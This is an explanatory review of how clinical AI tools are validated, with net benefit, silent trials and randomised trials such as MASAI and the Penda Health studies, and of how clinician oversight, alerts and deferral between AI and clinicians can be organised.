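In the Oxford trial, the chatbots working alone identified relevant conditions far more often than people using them did. Testing the software is therefore only part of validation, which means gathering evidence that a tool does what its intended use requires. The table starts with the cheapest step so that developers and hospitals can drop a poor tool early.

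| Step | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written intended use | What the tool must do, for whom, and what counts as success | Whether the tool can do it |
| External validation | How accurate the finished tool is on patients from elsewhere | Whether it will work in a particular hospital |
| Results by patient group | Whether a good average hides poor results for some patients | Accuracy in groups too small to measure |
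| Local silent trial | Accuracy on the hospital's current patients and data | What staff will do with the output |
| Study of clinicians using the tool | Whether they make better decisions with it, and what happens when it is wrong | Whether patients do better |
| Randomised trial on patient outcomes | Whether patients do better because of the tool | Rare harms, other settings and later versions |
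| Monitoring | Whether the tool stays accurate | Whether patients would do as well without it |

### Intended use, outside data and patient groups

A written intended use should name the patients, the user, when the tool runs, the action that follows and the outcome the tool predicts. Developers can easily choose the wrong outcome. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm selected too few Black patients. In a simulation that replaced cost with a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs accurately, so testing it against cost data would not have revealed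 the fault.

External validation can expose shortcuts that work only in the original hospitals, but its results depend on how the researchers count missed cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from five screening services of the UK's National Health Service. The system had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. Both sensitivities look low, probably because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, so many cancers found later counted as missed. If a buyer compared these sensitivities with another product's over two years, part of any difference would come from the different follow-up periods.

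Measuring a tool's sensitivity in each patient group requires many ill patients per group. A tool that catches 18 of 20 ill patients has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. If it catches 180 of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%. In a screening programme where 1% of people have the disease, a group needs about 20,000 members to include 200 ill patients. With smaller groups, a study may find no difference between them only because it had too few ill patients to detect one.

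### Net benefit

Sensitivity and specificity don't show whether the cases a tool finds are worth its false alarms. Net benefit puts both on one scale:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true alarms, FP the number of false alarms, N the number of patients, and p the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would order a test only if the risk of disease is at least 10% accepts nine unnecessary tests for each useful one. The harm of a false alarm is then one ninth of the benefit of a true alarm, and p/(1 − p) is that ratio.

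Take an alert with 23 true and 158 false alarms per 1,000 patients, close to what the first Epic sepsis model produced in Michigan. At p = 10%, its net benefit is

0.023 − 0.158 × 1/9 ≈ 0.0054

The alert is therefore worth as much as one that finds about five ill patients per 1,000 and never gives a false alarm. A hospital should compare this figure with those for acting on every patient and acting on none, neither of which needs software. The table is based on an assumed 66 ill patients per 1,000.

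| Risk at which one would act | Follow the alert | Act on everyone | Act on no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0147 | 0.0168 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0054 | −0.0378 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.0165 | −0.1675 | 0 |

The hospital would do better to check everyone if p is 5% and to ignore the alert if p is 20%. Following the alert is the best of the three options only when p is between about 5.3% and 12.7%. The upper limit is the alert's positive predictive value, since 23 of 181 alarms are true. The right value of p depends on what follows the alarm. Measuring a patient's pulse again may be worthwhile at a very low risk, but giving a toxic drug is justified only at a much higher one.

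The AUC is the same in all three rows of the table, so a hospital can't use it to decide whether to use the alert. The AUC can also be the same for two tools when one is the better choice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a hospital is choosing between two yes-or-no tests. Test A has a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 99%, and Test B has 90% and 60%. The AUC of a yes-or-no test is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so both have an AUC of 0.75. Test A gives 51 true alarms and 9 false ones, while Test B gives 90 and 360. At p = 20%, Test A has a net benefit of 0.049 and Test B has none. At p = 5%, Test B has the higher net benefit, 0.071 compared with 0.051.

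Net benefit can also overstate a tool's value, because the formula counts alarms about patients whom doctors are already treating as fully useful. In the Michigan study, only about 5 patients per 1,000 had sepsis, set off the alert and had not received antibiotics in time. If only those alarms count as useful, net benefit at p = 10% falls from 0.0054 to about −0.013.

### Silent trials

A silent trial runs the tool on current patients while hiding its output from the clinicians treating them. This tests the tool, without risk to anyone, on the scanners, record system and mix of patients it will be used with. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance, when the team ran it silently on new patients. The infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all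 changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

A tool that has passed a large external validation can still need adjustment at this stage. When Google's mammography system ran on 9,266 cases at 12 NHS sites, without affecting care, the researchers found a shift in the data that required a new threshold. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that an NHS hospital trust also hid the output of its chest X-ray software at first, and used the results to configure the software and prepare its safety documents.

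A silent trial should also include difficult inputs. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends checking for bias between patient groups and testing the tool on images that show anatomy unlike that in the training data or severe distortion from metal implants. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials and great variation in how researchers report them. A hospital therefore has to choose its own pass mark, and should do so before seeing the results. It can also calculate how long the trial must run. If 7% of admissions have sepsis, for example, it takes about 2,900 admissions to collect 200 cases.

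Hiding the output keeps automation bias out of the results, but it also prevents a silent trial from showing whether staff will act on an alarm. *AI as an intervention* suggests off-policy evaluation as a second inexpensive step before a randomised trial. Researchers use past records to estimate what would have happened if clinicians had followed the model's advice. In the simplest version, they compare patients whose doctors happened to do what the model would have advised with similar patients whose doctors did something else. The estimate is wrong if the doctors had reasons for their choices that nobody recorded, such as how ill a patient looked.

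### Studies of clinicians using the tool

The next step is to compare clinicians' decisions with and without the tool. Such a study should report results separately for right and wrong advice, because a small average gain can hide serious harm from wrong advice. It should also include users with different amounts of experience. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than others, though the studies disagreed. Only software that works without a clinician can skip this step. Sánchez describes a retinopathy system of this kind that had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial of 900 people with diabetes.

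The result of a clinician study can depend on who judges the decisions. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM advice at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with a three-year diploma examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and could revise it after receiving comments from an LLM. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the health worker's two plans without knowing which one the LLM had influenced. This comparison covered 491 patients.

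The health workers found the LLM's advice helpful and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. Academic physicians who later read some of these patients' notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With the advice, the health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more cases of the three conditions. They followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

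Abaluck and colleagues argue that a review of notes mainly checks whether the record is consistent and can't account for what the clinician missed or left out. If a health worker doesn't ask about a symptom, the LLM has no information about it but can still make the plan read better. The academic reviewers in this study also had the physician's note, so they could have spotted some omissions, but they still preferred the revised plans. The study is a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, and the physicians on site could also be wrong. It is still a strong reason to have someone examine the patients, because many evaluations of LLMs rely on graded notes.

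### The MASAI trial

The randomised Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a narrow tool on the task hospitals would buy it for. It took place in Sweden's national screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) lists four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported reading and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

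In the AI group, software called Transpara sorted the examinations by risk and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the examinations at low or intermediate risk and two read those at high risk. The final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). The detection rates come from the 2025 analysis, as Sánchez reports them.

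| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or higher | 38 | 48 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI support (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and their reading workload fell by 44%, which implies that nearly nine in ten examinations had only one reader. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists called back 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the control group for more tests, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

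The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers set out to show that this rate was at most 20% higher with AI than without it. It was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, which is just within the 20% limit. The trial therefore gives good evidence that reading most mammograms once, with AI, doesn't lead to many more missed cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, but this comes from the 75 and 89 cases in the table, which Gommers and colleagues compare only descriptively.

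Some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have harmed the patient. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner may help the patient, but others might never have caused symptoms.

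The higher sensitivity is not enough to settle the question, because sensitivity here means the share of all known cancers that screening found. It rises with each additional cancer found at screening, whether or not that cancer was dangerous. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial also tested only one version of one product in one country. In a programme where a single radiologist already reads each mammogram, there would be no second reading for the software to eliminate.

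### Trials of decision support and patient outcomes

Researchers have to choose between outcomes that respond quickly to a tool and outcomes that matter more to patients. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out that deaths are more clinically meaningful, but many other factors affect them, so the contribution of an LLM is harder to isolate. A stroke trial that Sánchez reviews measured a fast outcome, the time until doctors began removing clots. Four hospitals introduced software that detects blocked brain arteries, with each hospital starting at a different time, and doctors began removing clots about 11 minutes sooner. With 243 treated patients, the trial was too small to show whether they recovered better.

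The meta-analysis *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) pooled the results of five randomised trials, with 12,657 participants, that compared AI support with standard care.

 

The pooled effect was 0.18 standard deviations in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.362). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen result with AI would beat one without it about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. Without the most favourable trial, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The researchers would expect anything from a moderate benefit to slight harm in a new setting.

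Even this cautious result deserves less weight than a result from that many participants normally would. The participant total combines 58 physicians in one trial with thousands of patients in others. The text describes the largest trial as a test of chest X-ray software, but the reference list gives its subject as bleeding in the brain. The four image-reading trials have a pooled effect of 0.38, and the fifth trial, with 58 participants, seems too small to lower the overall effect to 0.18. The search ran until March 2026, but all five trials date from 2021 to 2023, and MASAI, with more than eight times as many participants, is not among them.

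A trial has now measured patient outcomes with an LLM. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, at 16 Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health. About half had an LLM built into their record system. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the LLM group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

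After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment reversed the direction of the raw result because the trial randomised clinicians, and the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the LLM group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, with an effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

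The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a trial in which experts reviewed 2,000 of the consultations and rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the LLM group. The Nigerian study is a reason for caution because its reviewers also preferred the LLM-assisted notes, but physicians who had seen the patients found little difference.

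### The evidence behind authorised devices

Few authorised devices have gone through the whole sequence. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that only three of the cleared devices were tested for their effect on patient outcomes. Most devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which requires a manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the older product had little clinical evidence, the new one can be cleared with little as well. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that this pathway does not require prospective testing on people.

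Three in 1,357 is less worrying than it sounds, because not every device needs an outcome trial. Accurate measurements are enough to validate software that measures organ volume, but a tool that changes who gets treated needs stronger evidence.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices (4.8%), half of them within about 1.2 years of authorisation. Only 13 of the 43 had a reported clinical performance study, with results by sex for one and by age for two. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing information on clinical studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall.

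This association doesn't prove that better studies would have prevented the recalls, which can also result from physical hazards or software delays. A low rate of recalls doesn't prove that tools are accurate either, since a tool can miss many cases without its users noticing, as the first Epic sepsis model did.

### Reporting standards

Researchers have agreed on checklists for reporting each kind of study, so that readers can judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

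| Standard | Type of study | What the report must include |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Development or validation of a prediction model | Source of the data, definitions of inputs and outcome, sample size, missing data, calibration as well as ranking, fairness between groups, availability of data and code |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | How researchers selected patients and established the true diagnosis, origin and division of the datasets, version and threshold of the tool, possible bias |
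| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale use with real patients | Who the users were, how the tool fitted into their work, how they responded to its advice, malfunctions, harms, changes to the tool during the study |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trial | Version of the tool, handling of poor or missing inputs, skills users needed, how the output affected decisions, analysis of errors |

A study can follow its reporting checklist and still find that the tool is useless, or test it on the wrong patients. The standards require researchers to disclose such facts but set no minimum accuracy. A buyer can use them to check for a specific item, such as the software version, and, if it is missing, ask the manufacturer why.

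### Monitoring and switching off

A tool that passes every test can become less accurate when a hospital replaces a scanner, changes a laboratory method or starts treating different kinds of patients. Before switching the tool on, the hospital should write down what it will measure, which result will lead it to switch the tool off, who can make that decision and how staff will work without the tool.

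Net benefit can set the limit. If doctors would act at a 10% risk, an alert does harm on balance once fewer than 10% of its alarms are true. Suppose the hospital checks 200 alarms each month and, as in the earlier example, expects about 25 to be true. If only 10 are, the share is 5%, with a confidence interval from about 3% to 9%, so the hospital should switch the alert off while it looks for the cause. The hospital must also check some patients who set off no alarm. In the example, 43 of 819 such patients are ill, and a review of alarms alone would not detect a rise in that number.

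An alert that leads to early treatment can appear in these figures as a false alarm, because the treatment may prevent organ damage and the patient may then never meet the criteria for sepsis. Hospitals can reduce this problem by having clinicians review a sample of records, or by withholding alerts from a random group where that is ethical.

Outcomes can also arrive late, as interval cancers do. In the meantime, a hospital can track the share of patients flagged, the number of missing inputs and how often clinicians reject the advice. Sánchez proposes the rejection rate as a safety indicator but notes that it still needs testing. A sudden change in any of these measures is a reason to investigate, though a steady figure doesn't prove that the tool is still accurate. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many proposals for monitoring and retiring tools but little evidence of how hospitals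 actually do it.

### Models that change faster than trials

LLM developers often replace a model within months, but a trial can take years, so its results may describe a version that nobody uses any more. MASAI began recruiting in April 2021, and its results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. Much of that time was spent waiting for cancers to appear, and better organisation could not have shortened that wait.

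But trials of short-term outcomes don't have to take years. The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients in about 12 weeks and followed each for 14 days. Publication took most of another year, but a clinic network can act on its own results before then. The objection is stronger for rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Enrolling that many at the Kenyan trial's pace would take nearly two and a half years, unless more clinics took part.

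A new version also doesn't require repeating every step. Developers can rerun stored cases within days, and a hospital can run the new version silently beside the old one for a few weeks. If the advice looks different to users, a new clinician study is worthwhile. For larger changes, a hospital network can keep a randomised comparison running in which some clinicians use the new version and others use the old one.

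Skipping these checks would be risky even though newer models are generally better. When the right option was missing, GPT-5 chose a wrong one more often than GPT-4o did. Retesting requires control over when the version changes. A hospital can secure that control in its contract with a supplier, but users of a public chatbot get whichever model the company currently provides.

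## How human oversight should be organised

Even a well-validated tool gives some wrong answers, and hospitals usually rely on a clinician to catch them. But a clinician who overrules the software will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose an AI system assesses N patients and gets a share e of them wrong. A clinician reviews every case, corrects a share d of the errors and wrongly overrules a share o of the correct answers. Then

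remaining errors = N × e × (1 − d) + N × (1 − e) × o

The figures in this table are illustrative. They assume 1,000 patients, an AI error rate of 5%, and a clinician who wrongly overrules 2% of the AI's correct answers.

| | No review | Clinician catches 80% of errors | Clinician catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors that remain | 50 | 10 | 35 |
| Correct answers wrongly overruled | 0 | 19 | 19 |
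| Total errors | 50 | 29 | 54 |

With these figures, review reduces the number of errors only if the clinician catches more than 38% of them (19 of 50). The formula counts all errors equally, so review could still be worthwhile if the clinician catches only 30% of errors but those are the dangerous ones.

To catch errors reliably, reviewers need information that did not come from the AI. A doctor who reads only an AI-written summary may notice that the AI's conclusion doesn't fit the summary, but not that the summary leaves out a symptom. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) identified 178 failures across 148 patients, and failures to reason about the patient's context outnumbered factual errors six to one. A reviewer can catch a factual error by checking a drug handbook, but often has to know the patient to see that standard advice doesn't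 suit them.

Reviewers also need time and skill. If a proper check takes three minutes, a clinician can review 20 cases an hour, so a schedule of 60 an hour leaves too little time to check every case properly. In the mammography experiment with planted errors, the least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow wrong suggestions, so a hospital that leaves review to its most junior doctors gets the least protection from that review.

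A reviewer must also be free to overrule the software without asking permission or getting a worse performance rating. Finally, reviewers need to find out what happened to their patients. Without that feedback, nobody can estimate d or o, and the hospital can't tell whether review prevents more errors than it causes.

### Which opinion comes first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 US physicians assess up to six written cases each with help from an AI. One group saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. The other group answered first, using their usual reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and revised their answers. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare the two assessments, point out disagreements and criticise each diagnosis.

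| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual sources | 75% |
| Physician first, AI second | 82% |
| AI first, physician second | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This does not settle which order is safer. The AI did well on these cases, so giving it more influence was likely to raise scores, and the study included no planted errors to show what happens when the AI is wrong.

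Asking the physician first leaves a record of what the physician thought without AI. Such a record let Everett and colleagues see that scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the AI's input and fell in 12. A hospital that compares these records with patients' eventual diagnoses can count how often the AI corrects its doctors and how often it misleads them.

The weakness of this order was that the AI's second opinion was not independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, and only 3% of the time when it had not. It had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers, but evidently this did not always work. It is more reliable to run the AI on the case without the physician's answers, store its output, and show it only after the physician has committed to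 a diagnosis.

In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues that used the same cases, access to ordinary GPT-4 raised scores by only two points. Everett and colleagues attribute their larger gain to the structured workflow. That is plausible, but their participants were also more used to AI, as only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Those who answered first also considered each case twice, which may have helped regardless of what the AI wrote.

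### Background checks at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. In February 2024 it introduced AI Consult, which used an LLM to comment on a patient's notes when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. In January 2025 Penda replaced it with a version that runs in the background.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer version, which sends the notes so far to GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means that the model found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red pop-up flags serious concerns, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can keep the original decision. Because clinicians write down their own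 view first, the AI has less opportunity to anchor them. A green tick after a missed diagnosis could still falsely reassure them.

The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025, and Penda randomly chose which clinicians got the tool. Physicians who did not know which visits had involved AI reviewed a sample of the notes. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the reviewing physicians.

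These reviewers judged only the notes, and the Nigerian study showed that notes can improve more than care. In the later randomised trial at Penda, the notes were again better with AI, but treatment failures did not clearly fall. Individual patients may still have benefited. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a Penda clinician who says the tool prompted her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

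Much of the harmful advice from the tool's first version got past clinicians. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The AI's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet 115 records (7.8%) contained an actively harmful recommendation, and 67 of these recommendations reached the clinician's final notes. The tool also fully removed a risk present in the clinician's original notes in 118 cases.

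According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), 46.2% of the harmful recommendations concerned unsuitable medication and 31.6% left out a critical possible diagnosis, and follow-up found no patient injured by these recommendations. Omissions make the count of 67 harder to interpret, because if the AI fails to mention a dangerous condition and the clinician doesn't think of it either, the final notes contain the same gap whether or not the clinician trusted the AI.

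Penda's own quality team had earlier checked 100 random cases from the first version and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. If the true rate of harmful advice had been 7.8%, a sample of 99 cases would contain none only about once in 3,000 attempts. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, and the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. A hospital that audits its own tool should have outsiders rate some of the same cases.

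### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see too many alerts start to dismiss them without reading them. In Penda's early tests, red alerts kept appearing because details of the patient's history were missing. The requests were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required clinicians to document far more than they usually did, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis safely. Because of a programming fault, closing one red alert could also trigger another, and clinicians had to close a series of pop-ups until engineers fixed it.

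Clinicians can also ignore alerts that are mostly right. Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red warning unresolved. In the first month, this "left in red" rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts than among colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Korom and colleagues report that the rate fell substantially after Penda introduced coaching and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits in which the AI's first response was red also fell, from 45% to 35%. This suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some of the problems, but more than a third of visits still triggered an alert meant for serious concerns.

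The randomised trial used no such incentives. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The experts rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. In many of these, clinicians must have followed part of the advice, since they ignored it completely in only 232.

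A low left-in-red rate is a risky target, though, because clinicians can also lower it by following bad advice. At the trial's rate, about four in a hundred red alerts give advice that a clinician should question. A better measure would be how often clinicians chose correctly, as judged by experts reviewing a sample of accepted and rejected alerts.

### Dividing cases between AI and clinicians

A hospital can let the AI decide some cases and send the rest to a clinician, instead of having a clinician review every answer. In learned deferral, software uses past cases to work out whether the AI or a clinician is more reliable for each kind of case. An early example is Google's CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023. It works with an existing diagnostic tool and needs the tool's score, the clinician's own opinion and the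 true diagnosis for each past patient. It finds the range of scores in which clinicians did better than the tool, and passes new cases in that range to a clinician.

An invented example with 1,000 scans shows how this can beat both the tool and the clinician.

| Tool's score | Scans | Tool's errors | Clinician's errors | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 6 | 18 | Tool |
| Middle | 200 | 60 | 30 | Clinician |
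| High | 200 | 8 | 14 | Tool |
| Total | 1,000 | 74 | 62 | 44 errors when divided |

On stored mammograms from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading without missing more cancers. Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Wilder and colleagues went further by training the diagnostic model itself to be strongest where pathologists were weakest. The Swedish screening trial later used a simpler division of labour in practice, with the AI's risk rating deciding whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram.

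Deferral has its own weaknesses. Nobody checks the cases that the tool decides, and a new scanner could shift the tool's scores so that the wrong cases go to the clinician. Hospitals also have to update the deferral rule as the tool and the clinicians change, which requires recent opinions from clinicians who have not seen the tool's output. Once everyone works with AI, hospitals will have such opinions only if they deliberately collect them.

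### Physicians who review AI consultations

Google has also developed the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), an LLM system that interviews patients by text chat. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version that is not allowed to give patients individual medical advice. It asks about symptoms and medical history, while a second AI agent checks each message and removes any diagnosis or treatment advice. The system then drafts a medical note and a message to the patient. Before the patient hears any diagnosis, a physician reads the draft alongside the full transcript, edits it, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

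In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, the researchers compared AMIE with early-career physicians and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all under the same ban on giving advice. Independent physicians rated AMIE's interviews and proposals higher than either group's, and the final decisions after review were also better. Reviewing AMIE's work took less time than physicians' own consultations had in earlier studies.

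The comparison probably underestimates human clinicians, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge, because they had to interview patients without discussing what might be wrong, which doctors don't normally do. The physician can check AMIE's summary against the transcript, which is a strength of the design. But the transcript contains only answers to the questions AMIE asked, and nobody has examined the patient. A physician who suspects a gap has to contact the patient, which takes up some of the time saved.

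A later study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), tested AMIE with real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues had it interview 100 adults up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, and a physician watched every chat live. No physician had to stop a chat, but with only 100 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be around 3%. Three times, the physician added to or corrected what AMIE said, for example about when to seek emergency care. The study excluded emergencies, mental health complaints and known pregnancies.

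AMIE's list included the eventual diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, and its first suggestion was correct in 55. But in 52 cases, no test confirmed the eventual diagnosis. It often came from clinicians who could read AMIE's list, so some of the agreement may reflect AMIE's influence on them. Physicians who compared AMIE's work with the clinicians', without knowing which was which, found the diagnoses similar in quality but rated the clinicians' treatment plans as more practical and cost-effective.

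The study also showed that clinicians in a busy clinic may miss the review step. In 16 of 60 surveys, they reported that they had not had a chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. Requiring approval, as in the earlier design, would force them to open the case but could not make them read it carefully. The system also saves no physician time as long as a physician watches every chat.

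### Training clinicians to adjust their trust

A reviewer who trusts the AI equally in every case will either miss many errors or reject much good advice. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend that research aim for "appropriate trust", which means relying on AI only when its advice deserves it.

*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) describes an experiment with 20 physicians in Japan. Every physician read 20 cases, each with a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI system that questions patients in the waiting room. Half of the physicians also had to judge whether the correct diagnosis was on the list. They diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

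Physicians judged the AI's lists correctly only 61.5% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, because the researchers chose the cases so that half of the lists contained the correct diagnosis. Physicians who judged a list correctly were much more likely to get the diagnosis right, but this doesn't show that better judgement of AI leads to better diagnosis, because a doctor who already knows the diagnosis can easily tell whether it is on the list.

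The study was small and used an older type of AI, but its result fits the later trials with planted errors. Physicians remained vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of AI training, but did better when a red, amber or green light showed which recommendations other models rated as doubtful. Telling clinicians to be more careful gives them no new information about the case in front of them. Training would probably work better if it used the hospital's own tool, included that tool's typical mistakes and gave clinicians the correct diagnosis after each case.

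### Sharing errors between hospitals

A single hospital may see too few cases to recognise a pattern in a tool's mistakes. Suppose a tool makes a particular dangerous mistake once in 10,000 cases, and a hospital uses it for 5,000 patients a year. The hospital would see the mistake about once every two years and could easily dismiss it as a one-off. A hundred such hospitals would see it about 50 times a year between them, but only someone who received all their reports would notice the pattern.

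Penda's safety team quickly reviewed every adverse event and found none that the AI's advice had directly caused. Because these reviews start only after a patient is harmed, they miss bad advice that a clinician rejected or that happened to do no harm. Reports of such near misses would be especially useful to other hospitals, because they can reveal a fault before it injures anyone. Each report should include the software version, so that other hospitals can tell whether their own copy is affected, as well as the information the AI received, its output, what the clinician did and what happened to the patient.

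Hospitals should also share information about technical faults. Penda discovered that the software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, making its advice arrive too late, only by watching them work. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. Korom and colleagues published this problem and the fault that caused repeated pop-ups, so other clinics can test for both before installing a similar tool.

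### The case for more autonomy

As AI improves, a reviewer finds fewer errors to correct but has just as many chances to overrule a correct answer. If the error rate in the opening example falls from 5% to 1%, the AI makes 10 errors per 1,000 patients without review. A clinician who wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers would introduce about 20 new errors, so review would increase the total number of errors even if the clinician corrected every AI error.

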